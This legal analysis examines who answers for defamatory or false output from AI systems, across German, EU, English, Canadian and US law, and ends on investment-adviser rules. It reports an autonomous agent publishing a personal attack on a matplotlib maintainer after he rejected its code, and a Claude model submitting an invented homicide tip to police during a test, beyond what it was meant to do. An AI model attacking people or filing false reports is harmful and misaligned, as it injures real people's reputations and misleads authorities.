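The Munich court refused to extend the rule to AI Overviews. The overviews presented the results in new words, under new headings and with added advice. They also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. People don't need overviews to find their way around the internet, because they can use the ordinary list of links, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so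 the court treated the text as Google's own statement. Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

The court's case is strongest on the invented claims. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies, although Google has said that its Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The publishers could not have sued the pages' writers, who had never made the accusation. If Google was not responsible either, the court pointed out, people in the publishers' position would have a gap in their protection.

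At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that readers' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines that mislead people who don't read the article. An overview is also complete in itself, and the court found no warning in it that the content might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

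This is nearly the opposite of Walters v. OpenAI, where warnings and a sceptical reader helped the company. The facts explain part of the difference, because ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open his link. Another difference is that the Georgia judge asked how a reasonable person in Riehl's position would have understood the summary, while the Munich court considered Google's users in general.

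Free speech did not help Google much either. The court classed the phrase about dubious practices as an opinion, and German constitutional law protects even groundless opinions. But an algorithm had produced this one and it expressed nobody's conviction, so the court treated it mainly as part of Google's business and gave it less weight. The opinion also rested on false facts. Peter Salib starts from a similar observation about AI output in the United States, but he would remove free speech protection altogether.

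The court prohibited Google from repeating eight accusations about the publishing house and seven about the related company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. By then Google's overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious business. The court still issued the order because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims, and could not rule out that the AI would produce them again.

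The publishers lost on two points. The court did not consider the statement that they worked with a debt collector damaging enough to spare them from having to prove it false, and they had not done so. It also refused to prohibit a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts dishonestly, because it found that neither overview contained it. That finding is odd, since the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

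*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was set to appeal. An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court and end there, because the Federal Court of Justice does not hear appeals about interim injunctions.

### Why the publishers did not have to prove fault

German courts base these orders on § 1004 of the Civil Code, which lets property owners stop interference with their property. Courts apply it by analogy to the reputation of people, associations and companies. They can order anyone who causes the interference to stop, even if that person or company was not at fault. A company that only contributes to someone else's interference can usually be ordered to stop only if it neglected a duty to check. This is why it mattered so much whether the overviews were Google's own statements.

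The speaker also has to prove that a factual claim is true if it seriously damages someone's reputation. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but the court held that complaints by unknown users on rating sites did not establish the facts. In interim proceedings, a sworn statement can be enough evidence. The publishers used one to show that they had no connection with the other companies, and they obtained their order about four months after the first search.

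A German plaintiff who only wants an injunction doesn't have to prove fault or damages, so very little of what defeated Walters would matter there. But an injunction brings no compensation, and damages under § 823 of the Civil Code require intent or negligence, so in Germany too, Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar installer, would have to argue about how careful Google was. US judges, by contrast, are very reluctant to prohibit speech before a trial has established that it is false, so a plaintiff may wait years for damages while the statement stays online.

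Under the German approach, Mara's filter and week of testing would be no defence to an injunction. If her agent then repeated the accusation, a court could fine her for breaching the injunction only if the breach was intentional or negligent. A company that can't fully control its model's wording would presumably argue that its breach was neither. Mara would find that argument harder to make, because she could switch her agent off.

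### Do the German rulings form a line?

The German decision closest to a case about an agent's post concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users publicly from its own account on X. In August 2025, a Grok post named the campaign group Campact among organisations that depended heavily on state funding. Campact denied receiving any state money. xAI had the chance to respond but submitted nothing on the point, and on 23 September LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the company from spreading the claim.

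The Hamburg court held that AI authorship made no difference. It reasoned that users would, if anything, give Grok's posts extra weight because Grok's output included a claim to be based on facts. The court found xAI responsible for the posts as the operator of the account, and found that xAI had adopted them as its own by presenting them there.

This order is short, and xAI barely contested it. xAI both supplied the model and ran the account, so the court didn't have to choose between developer and operator. But the court's reasoning depends on who ran the account, which in Mara's case is Mara. Living abroad might not protect her. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court based its jurisdiction on the post, which was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association.

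A regional court in Kiel had reached a similar result in 2024 in a case that did not involve a chatbot. A business-information portal used software to gather official notices, and the software attached one to the wrong company, making it appear to face removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the portal directly liable even though no person had handled the entry, because the portal had chosen to leave the work to software. *SR Legal Monitor Q4 2024* (2024) lists this as a case about "incorrectly programmed AI", but the program was presumably much simpler than a language model.

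The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 in a case about false statements by a chatbot on a medical practice's website. A consumer association had sued Aesthetify, which runs the site. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not yet final in June and could still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. Unlike the Munich case, this one could therefore produce a decision from Germany's highest civil court.

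Lawyers are already drawing broad lessons from German chatbot litigation. MME (2026) reports a higher regional court's position that whoever uses a chatbot on their site bears the risk of hallucination, at least under unfair-competition law. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* describes a court's reasoning that the company itself commits the infringement, because AI is not a "third party" whose misconduct the company merely failed to prevent. This matches the analysis in American agency law that treats AI as a tool, except that it doesn't require proof of carelessness.

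A Berlin court took a different view of Google's summaries four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company objected that Google's AI named the company's brands when users asked for "scent twins", which are cheaper imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected its trademark and unfair-competition claims. It held that a reasonable user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. In the court's view, the summary's content depended on what others had published, and Google did not steer it.

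Commentators disagree about how much the decisions conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds "markedly different views" of the search company's role and argues that the Berlin court's view is closer to the traditional distinction between authors and intermediaries. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the decisions "are not necessarily contradictory", because the summaries in the Berlin case largely stayed within the search results and trademark law addresses a narrower question. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the brand in its own commercial communication.

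SKW Schwarz seems right about the outcomes, but the courts disagree about control. The Munich court stressed that only Google influences the algorithms, while the Berlin court stressed that Google doesn't determine what a given answer contains. Both descriptions are accurate, so courts have to decide whether designing the system or choosing the wording is the kind of control that counts. For invented accusations, the Munich court's answer is better, because otherwise the victim has nobody to sue. In the Berlin case, the perfume company could still sue the sellers of the imitations.

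The Berlin reasoning would not help Mara in any case, because her agent's post did not summarise search results and was meant to promote her own app. The German rulings on false statements therefore all suggest that the person or company that presents the output is liable, but the Federal Court of Justice has not yet confirmed them.

### When a platform's own AI falls outside the EU's hosting exemption

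The social network that carried the post would rely on the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 6, a service is not liable for information it stores at a user's request as long as it does not know the information is illegal. Against a claim for damages, the service must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove or block the content.

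This gives a complaint much more force than it has in the United States, where a service can ignore one under Zeran v. America Online. But the reviewer's complaint counts as knowledge only if a careful service could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, so a bare denial that she takes money from a competitor might not be enough. The exemption doesn't prevent courts from ordering a service to stop a violation, as the Munich court noted.

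The Article 6 exemption covers only information that a user provided. The Munich court held that Google could not rely on it for AI Overviews, because Google was doing more than hosting. A built-in agent that wrote and published posts for a social network would probably fall outside the exemption for the same reason. The answer is less clear when a user asks the network's writing tool for a draft and then posts it. The user has asked the network to store the post, but some of the words came from the network's own software. A court might ask how much the tool added, much as Judge Seeborg did with Meta's advertising tools.

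The Munich court was willing to consider a rule under which Google, even without the exemption, would have to check an overview only after a complaint. But the duty would cover every violation that a comparison with the sources could reveal, not just obvious ones. Grünecker suspects that this will matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is.

### Defamation in England and Canada

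English and Canadian courts award damages without proof of fault. In both countries, the law presumes that a defamatory statement is false unless the defendant proves it true. Canadian law also presumes damage. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires the claimant to show serious harm to reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss.

If the reviewer sued in either country, she would therefore avoid most of the argument about Mara's state of mind, and Mara would need a defence. In Canada, Mara could try responsible communication on a matter of public interest, but that defence requires diligence in verifying the accusation, and nobody had verified it. Canada's best-known chatbot ruling, against Air Canada, is little help here because it concerned misrepresentation, not defamation.

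Innocent dissemination protects people such as booksellers who pass on a libel without knowing it. England's statutory version covers only someone who was not the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher, who took reasonable care, and who had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory statement. Mara might count as an editor even if she didn't write the post, because the term includes anyone with responsibility for the decision to publish, and she had handed that decision to software. She would also struggle to show reasonable care after leaving an agent to post unsupervised. The social network has a much stronger claim to the defence, at least until the reviewer complains.

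Section 5 of the 2013 Act adds a defence for the operator of a website, here the network, if it did not post the statement itself. The defence fails if the reviewer can't identify who posted the accusation and has sent a proper complaint, and the network has not followed the prescribed procedure. The network normally has 48 hours to contact the account holder, and must remove the post if it gets no adequate reply. This procedure helps the reviewer when the agent's operator is anonymous. If the network's own built-in agent had posted the accusation, the network would have trouble showing that somebody else did.

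An English precedent from 2009 supports a different answer from the Munich ruling. In Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica, the High Court held that Google was not the publisher of a defamatory snippet in its search results, because the user chose the search terms and no person at Google had any input. A developer could cite this case to argue that it is not the publisher of its AI's output. The comparison is weak when the model invents the accusation, because Google's snippet only repeated words from another website.

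### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. In complex cases, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

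This is of little use to the reviewer because the directive generally doesn't cover her losses. Individuals can claim for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Companies can't claim at all. Under the directive's preamble, pure financial loss and violations of privacy should not by themselves trigger this liability, and damage to reputation isn't among the covered harms either. The limit exists because one false sentence can cost many people money, and a manufacturer that is liable without fault could not easily predict or insure against such losses. The reviewer's best chance would be to claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but she would still have to show that a defect in the model caused it.

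The AI Liability Directive, a companion law the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped her more. It was meant to make fault-based claims easier when an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the harm. Courts could have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and the output. National law would have decided which losses counted, so the directive could have covered reputational harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year.

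The Munich court found that the AI Act lets an injured company complain to the market regulator but otherwise leaves it with whatever remedies already exist.

### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

Europeans can also challenge false output about themselves as inaccurate data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever controls the processing of personal data to keep it accurate, and lets people demand correction or deletion. In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block certain answers.

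Its complaint of March 2025 was much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT replied that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, and mixed this with true details such as his home town. Unlike defamation law, the GDPR's accuracy rule does not require that anyone else has read the answer, so people who discover a falsehood before anyone else does may be able to rely on it.

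The reviewer could use this route against Mara as well as the developer. Mara decided why and how her agent would process information, which is roughly the definition of a controller. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that the exemption does not cover publishing online to an unlimited audience. Regulators can order corrections and impose fines, and a person who has suffered actual harm, including distress, can sue for compensation. Companies have no such rights, so the Munich publishers could not use the GDPR.

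Platforms may also have less protection under EU data-protection law than under the ordinary hosting rules. In December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, a marketplace website that had carried an anonymous advertisement falsely presenting a woman as a sex worker. It held that the site could not use the EU's older hosting exemption to avoid its data-protection duties, which included checking for sensitive data before publication. An agent's invented claim about someone's health or sex life would count as sensitive data, but an accusation of taking secret payments probably wouldn't.

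## Who answers when an unattended agent accuses a real person?

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular open-source charting library. This incident is the closest real counterpart to Mara's case, but Shambaugh would find it harder to win in court than her reviewer would, because much of the post was probably not defamatory.

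### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent ran on the OpenClaw framework and had its own account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. It submitted a change meant to make matplotlib slightly faster, in response to an issue labelled as a good first task, according to Willison (2026). Shambaugh closed the submission. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the project had reserved that issue for human contributors, and its volunteers were already struggling with a wave of AI-generated code.

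The agent replied with a link to a blog post, dated 11 February, about Shambaugh. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the post used his past contributions to portray him as a hypocrite and accused him of selfishness. It also accused him of prejudice. The agent soon published an apology, conceding it had crossed a line, and kept submitting code to other projects.

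Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, The Shamblog, and invited whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotes he had never given. His blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guessed there that the reporters had used a chatbot and that it had made up plausible quotes when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes and withdrew the article.

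The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's summary, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was posted, and had usually told the agent to answer comments itself. Its standing instructions encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down. The operator did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the post.

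Nobody has verified this account. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), pointed out that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Whether it was autonomous would change the lawsuit. A court could examine what the operator knew and intended if they asked for the attack, but if their story is true, the case depends on how carefully they supervised the agent.

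### Fact and opinion

The US Supreme Court refused to create a blanket exemption for opinion in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), where a newspaper column had implied that a wrestling coach lied under oath. Calling a statement an opinion doesn't protect it if it implies a false fact. But a plaintiff can't win if the statement can't be proved false, or if readers wouldn't take it as fact. Courts also generally protect an opinion if the writer gives the true facts behind it, because readers can then judge it for themselves.

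Some of the MJ Rathbun post was true. Shambaugh did close the submission because it came from an AI agent. He can't sue over those statements, however unfairly the post presented them.

The charge of prejudice is probably opinion. An accusation that someone refused to hire a particular person because of her race would be factual, but here the supposed victim was software and the post described what Shambaugh had done to it, so readers could decide for themselves whether that was prejudice. "Hypocrite" and "selfish" are probably opinion too, as is the post's speculation that he felt threatened by competition from AI, which readers would probably recognise as a guess about his motives.

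The comparison between the agent's code and Shambaugh's is factual, because someone could measure how much time each change saved, but a wrong figure would do his reputation little harm. He would have a better claim over invented details of his conduct. aithreatwatch's *Attacked by a Bot* describes the post as mixing real information about him with false claims. He would have to quote each false claim exactly and show that it was damaging. An opinion can also lose its protection if it is based on an invented fact, so a charge of hypocrisy could be defamatory if it depended on something he never did.

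Mara's reviewer avoids most of this difficulty. Either she takes money from a competitor or she doesn't.

An English court might be less willing than an American one to protect an opinion that nobody holds. The Defamation Act 2013 protects honest opinion, but the defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. A separate rule covers publishing an opinion that "another person" wrote, but it is awkward to apply to software. An operator who had never read the post would struggle to show that they honestly held the views in it. American courts mostly consider how readers would understand the words, so the lack of a human author matters much less there.

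### What Shambaugh would have to prove against each defendant

The operator is the obvious defendant. Shambaugh would have to prove a false and damaging statement of fact and some degree of fault. He was probably a private figure when the post appeared, so he would need to show only negligence. The operator might reply that the dispute made Shambaugh a public figure. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in Hutchinson v. Proxmire (1979), holding that people accused of defamation can't create their own defence by making the plaintiff famous.

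The operator's own disclosures are good evidence of negligence. The instructions favoured confrontation, the agent had a public blog, and nobody reviewed what it wrote about named people. For the first post, the operator could plausibly answer that a personal attack was hard to foresee from a coding agent's brief. That answer would be much weaker for anything the agent published during the next six days, if the operator had seen the reaction by then.

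Shambaugh could use the agent's apology as an admission by the operator only if the operator wrote or adopted it. The apology doesn't undo the publication, though a prompt correction can reduce damages in some states. The parties would also dispute the harm to Shambaugh. Many readers sympathised with him, but he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

An operator would also try to get the case dismissed early. Most states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let defendants seek quick dismissal of weak lawsuits over speech on public issues and often recover their legal fees. Whether open-source projects should accept code from AI agents is arguably a public issue, so a plaintiff who sues mainly over insults could have to pay the operator's legal fees.

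A claim against OpenClaw's author would have to rest on negligence or defective design, since the author neither wrote the post nor ran the account. Shambaugh would need to identify a feasible, safer design that would probably have prevented the attack, such as requiring approval by default for posts about named people. The author would reply that the operator chose the agent's personality and accounts and left it unsupervised. Product liability law in both the United States and the EU is also poorly suited to claims for reputational harm.

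To sue a model developer, Shambaugh would first have to find out whose model wrote the post. The operator claimed to have switched between several providers so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. The rule in Summers v. Tice (1948) would not help Shambaugh much. In that case, two hunters had both fired carelessly towards the plaintiff, who couldn't tell which of them had hit him, and California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. But a developer whose model had only been used to fix code wouldn't have been careless towards Shambaugh. With the right logs he could identify the developer, but he would still need the evidence of negligence that Walters lacked against OpenAI.

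GitHub hosted both the discussion and the agent's blog. Section 230 would very probably protect GitHub, since the post came from outside the company. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts but require a human to set up each one and take responsibility for what it does. Shambaugh couldn't easily enforce the operator's promise to GitHub, but he could cite it as evidence that the operator had accepted that responsibility.

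The liability of people who repeated the accusations depends on how they did it. Section 230 protects users who shared the post unchanged online. A journalist who repeats an accusation in an article is responsible for the article, and under the traditional rule, naming the source is not a defense. But an article reporting that an agent had attacked Shambaugh, and explaining why the attack was unfair, would be unlikely to lead readers to believe the accusations.

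Ars Technica made a different kind of mistake by attributing invented quotes to Shambaugh himself. In Masson v. New Yorker (1991), the Supreme Court held that a made-up quotation can be defamatory, for example by making the speaker look dishonest or foolish. The quotation Shambaugh reproduced had him warning that agents can research people and publish stories about them at scale. That is a sensible thing to say, so he would struggle to show that it damaged him. If it had, fault would have been easier to prove against Ars Technica than against the agent's operator, because Ars Technica could have checked the quotes with him before publishing.

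### Finding an anonymous operator

A plaintiff who doesn't know the operator's name can sue an unnamed defendant, usually called John Doe, and ask the court for permission to send subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. State court is often the better choice, because a federal court generally needs to know which state the defendant is from before it can hear a defamation case.

The first subpoena would go to GitHub for the account's email address and login records, which may include IP addresses. An internet provider can match an IP address to a customer. If the plaintiff knows which model the agent used, they can also subpoena its developer to find out who paid for the account. The operator may have used a virtual private network or a reseller of several companies' models, so each answer may only lead to another company. Companies delete old login records, so a lawyer would normally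 write to them at once and ask them to preserve the data.

Payment details are probably easier to get than prompts. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally prevents communications services from giving message contents to private litigants, but it lets the services disclose account records. It is unclear whether the law covers a model developer's logs. Once the operator is known, the plaintiff can demand the prompts from the operator instead.

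The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so courts require more than a filed complaint before they unmask a speaker. In Dendrite v. Doe (2001), a software company wanted to identify a critic who had posted about it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court required the company to try to notify the critic, quote the exact statements, and produce evidence for each element of its claim. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the company's case and its need for the name against the critic's right to stay anonymous. The company lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

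Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a simpler test in Doe v. Cahill (2005), after a town councilman sued over anonymous posts about his character and mental state. The court kept the notice requirement, dropped the separate weighing of interests, and asked for enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which OpenAI defeated Walters. It excused public figures from proving actual malice before the speaker is identified, because a plaintiff can hardly prove what an unknown person was thinking. The councilman still lost because the court thought readers would take the posts as opinion.

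The outcome of Cahill is a bad sign for Shambaugh. Unless he could point to a damaging invented fact, a court applying either test would probably refuse to identify the operator. Mara's reviewer would have a good chance of getting the operator identified, because she could deny the payments under oath and the accusation is plainly a claim of fact.

Shambaugh could argue that this protection should not cover a post the operator never read, because nobody was exercising a right to speak anonymously, especially as the operator disclaims the post. The argument has some force, but a court should be slow to accept it before it has evidence about who wrote the words. Otherwise, companies could unmask human critics by alleging that a bot wrote the criticism. Judges can apply the usual tests and give the operator's anonymity less weight later, if the evidence supports it. They should also extend Cahill's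 exception to negligence, because the operator has the evidence about supervision.

The way plaintiffs give notice also needs some adjustment. The Dendrite court suggested posting notice on the message board where the statements had appeared. If an unattended agent posted the statements, it might read the notice and even reply without the operator knowing. An email from the host to the person who registered the account is more likely to reach a human, though the agent may be handling that inbox too.

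### When nobody can be found

A lawsuit against John Doe can't continue indefinitely. Federal courts normally give a plaintiff 90 days to deliver the complaint to the defendant, though judges can extend this. The time limit for suing over defamation is one year in many states and usually runs from the first publication. In many courts, naming John Doe does not pause this time limit. In a state with a one-year limit, Shambaugh's deadline is in February 2027.

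Even a judgment against an unknown operator may not get the post removed. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, but California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred an order making Yelp delete the reviews. The victim can still ask the host to enforce its own rules, ask search engines to stop listing the page, and publish a reply, as Shambaugh did.

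If the operator can't be found, the remaining targets are companies that can be identified and can pay damages, which creates a temptation to stretch the law against them. But a missing operator doesn't make the developer negligent. If a developer or host had sold anonymous access to publishing agents and kept no records of who was using them, a plaintiff could argue that this choice foreseeably left victims without a remedy. However, no settled duty requires such companies to keep records for future plaintiffs.

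No lawsuit over the MJ Rathbun post appears to have followed.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In the other incident, Anthropic was both developer and operator, so nobody had to search for the operator. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented witness account to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic was running the model in an automated test. The model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

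The message claimed that its writer had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. But the page contained no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". The company acknowledged, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), that those instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

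The tip went to spam, and no person reviewed it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it on 28 September and ended the test that day, but did not tell the police until 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with other cases in which Claude submitted forms it should not have, and describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal.

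A defamation claim over this tip would almost certainly fail because the message identified nobody, and no officer seems to have read it before Anthropic explained that it was false.

### If the tip had named a suspect

Suppose the model had named a man who lived on that street, and a detective had questioned him. He could show that the words were about him and that somebody had received them. Anthropic would then probably claim privilege, a defence that protects certain statements even if they are false and damaging.

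The law protects reports to the police because witnesses might otherwise stay silent for fear of a lawsuit. Most states give a conditional privilege, which a person loses by lying or by reporting with reckless disregard for the truth. Some states give an absolute privilege, which protects even a malicious accuser from a defamation suit. A Pennsylvania appeals court did this in Pawlowski v. Smorto (1991) for statements meant to persuade the police to start criminal proceedings. California stopped giving absolute privilege to knowingly false reports in 2021.

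In Pennsylvania, absolute privilege for an accusation depends on why the speaker made it. In Schanne v. Addis (2015), the state's Supreme Court refused the privilege to a woman who had accused her former teacher of misconduct, because she had not made the accusation to start proceedings against him. Anthropic wrote that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone. If that is right, nobody was trying to start a prosecution, and the company has little claim to absolute privilege. A conditional privilege would also be a poor fit, since no witness had information to report. The man Claude accused would still have to prove fault, and like other plaintiffs, he would have difficulty showing that a person at the company was reckless about words no person had read.

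### The crime of making a false report

The Philadelphia tip quite closely fits one of Pennsylvania's false-report offences, which covers anyone who pretends to give the police information about an offence while knowing that they have none. A more serious version covers knowingly false information given with the intent to implicate someone else, so it wouldn't apply to a tip that named nobody.

Both offences require knowledge, and apparently no one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. For offences like these, Pennsylvania generally holds a company responsible only if its board or a senior manager authorised, carried out or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Prosecutors would need to show, for example, that a manager knew the test was sending false reports and let it run. Judge Seeborg suggested in Bouck v. Meta that a company might acquire knowledge through its software,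 but that was an early ruling in a civil case, and convicting a company on that theory would be a much larger step.

The nine-day delay between discovery and notification doesn't establish the offence, which concerns submitting the tip, not being slow to correct it. The delay would matter more in a negligence suit if the tip had misled detectives during that time.

It is easier to argue that Anthropic was careless than that it committed a crime. It sent a model to random live websites with permission to perform tasks, and its list of forbidden actions left out an obvious one. Anthropic may also have had a warning. Novaknown relays reports that its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one of them in May. If someone at the company noticed the May application at the time, a false submission in July was easier to foresee, and if no one did, a plaintiff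 could ask why monitoring had missed it.

But a negligence claim requires harm, and the spam filter prevented most of it. The police might sue over the hours they spent investigating afterwards, but that claim would be uncertain because American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services. A family that learned from the news about a false lead in their relative's case might be distressed, but courts rarely award damages for distress caused by carelessness that put no one in physical danger.

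No lawsuit or criminal charge over the tip appears to have followed. ABC News mentions a suit against OpenAI, but it concerns an alleged break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI start-up Hugging Face.

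## When does an agent's talk about money become regulated investment advice?

US law on investment advice regulates a kind of business, so what Mara knew about a post matters much less than in a defamation suit. Someone who gives investment advice for a living must usually register, and they can break that rule even if their messages are accurate, harm nobody and are sent without a human seeing them first.

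Suppose Mara's app has grown. She now charges $8 a month, and her agent covers the stock market. It could post the same note to all subscribers each morning, answer a subscriber who asks whether she holds too much of one company's stock, or log in to a subscriber's brokerage account and trade. The law treats these three services very differently.

### The definition and its exception for publishers

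The U.S. Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or buying and selling them. The definition also covers people who issue reports on securities for compensation as part of a regular business. Securities include shares, bonds and fund units, so advice on paying off a credit card falls outside the Act.

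In 1987, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance that interprets the other requirements broadly. Under it, compensation means any economic benefit, even without a separate fee for advice. People are in the business if they present themselves as advisers, charge separately for advice, or recommend specific securities more than rarely. Courts don't have to follow the staff's interpretation.

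Software can't register, so any duty to register falls on whoever runs the service. The definition doesn't mention intent, so Mara couldn't avoid it by saying she never meant to recommend a particular share.

The Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration after he was convicted of offenses that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters, the largest of which recommended specific shares to between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC asked a court to stop him because he was no longer registered.

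All eight justices who took part ruled for Lowe. Five held that the Act is aimed at people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Lowe's newsletters recommended the same shares to everyone, so he was a publisher and not an adviser. The other three thought that he was an adviser but that the First Amendment prevented the government from banning his newsletters on that ground.

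The majority read "bona fide" as "genuine", meaning that the publication contains disinterested commentary rather than a promoter's advertising. The phrase describes the publication, not its publisher, so Lowe's convictions didn't count against him. The requirement of "general and regular" circulation excludes "hit and run tipsters" and people who send bulletins when something happens in the market.

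### The same note for every subscriber

If Mara's app were free and earned nothing, she would not be an adviser, because nobody would be compensating her. Once she charges for it, she needs the publisher exclusion. The morning note probably qualifies because it goes to all subscribers on a schedule and doesn't consider what any of them owns. It shouldn't matter much that software wrote the note, since the exclusion depends on what the publication is like.

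Mara could still lose the exclusion because of when the agent posts. Lowe had advertised his main newsletter as twice-monthly but produced only eight issues in 15 months. The Court accepted it as regular anyway, because it saw no sign that he had timed the issues to market events. An agent that wakes every half hour and posts when a share price jumps is timing its posts to market events. Newspapers also publish faster when markets move, so a court would probably ask whether the alerts accompany a steady publication or are the whole product.

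Mara could also lose the publisher's exclusion if her commentary isn't disinterested. There was no evidence that Lowe traded in the shares he wrote about. If a company secretly paid for praise of its shares, Mara would resemble the touts whom the Court distinguished from genuine publishers.

Writing a different newsletter for each of thousands of readers would have been expensive in 1985, but an AI agent can do it easily. Adjusting the vocabulary for beginners is presumably harmless. But if the agent opens each version with the shares that reader owns and says whether to sell them, the service is no longer impersonal, even if every subscriber receives it at the same time.

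As long as the exclusion applies, Mara doesn't have to register and doesn't owe subscribers an adviser's duties. The general laws against securities fraud still apply to her.

### An answer about one person's portfolio

Lowe's newsletters also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. He did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personalised advice, so the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the hotline was legal, but its reasoning leaves little doubt that it was not. If a subscriber tells Mara's agent her age, savings and holdings and asks what to sell, the agent's answer is the personal advice that the Act was written to regulate.

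Yun Soo Oh Park, known online as Tokyo Joe, sold stock tips through a website, emails and a chat room. When the SEC accused him of fraud under the Advisers Act, he argued that he wasn't an adviser because he had not given personalised advice. In 2000, a federal court in Chicago refused to dismiss the case. An agent that publishes general commentary and then answers each reader's follow-up question faces a similar risk of being treated as an adviser.

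Mara would therefore probably have to register. Small advisers usually register with a state, but an SEC exemption lets some firms that advise only through an interactive website register with the SEC instead. Automated services known as robo-advisers already operate as registered advisers, so the law allows software to compose the advice as long as a registered firm is responsible for it.

A registered adviser owes clients fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, which means giving suitable advice and putting the client's interests first. According to *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, a single generic prompt would probably fail the duty of care because it ignores the client's risk tolerance, cash needs and goals. An adviser who follows a model's suggestions without checking them also risks a breach. Mara would owe these duties even without registering, because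 the Act's ban on defrauding clients covers anyone who meets the definition of an adviser.

Clients are also entitled to know how an adviser produces its advice. The SEC charged the investment firm BlueCrest Capital with failing to disclose that an algorithm managed a significant share of client assets and performed worse than the firm's human traders. BlueCrest had referred only to "quantitative strategies". Mara couldn't rely on a phrase that vague if her agent performed worse than a method she had advertised.

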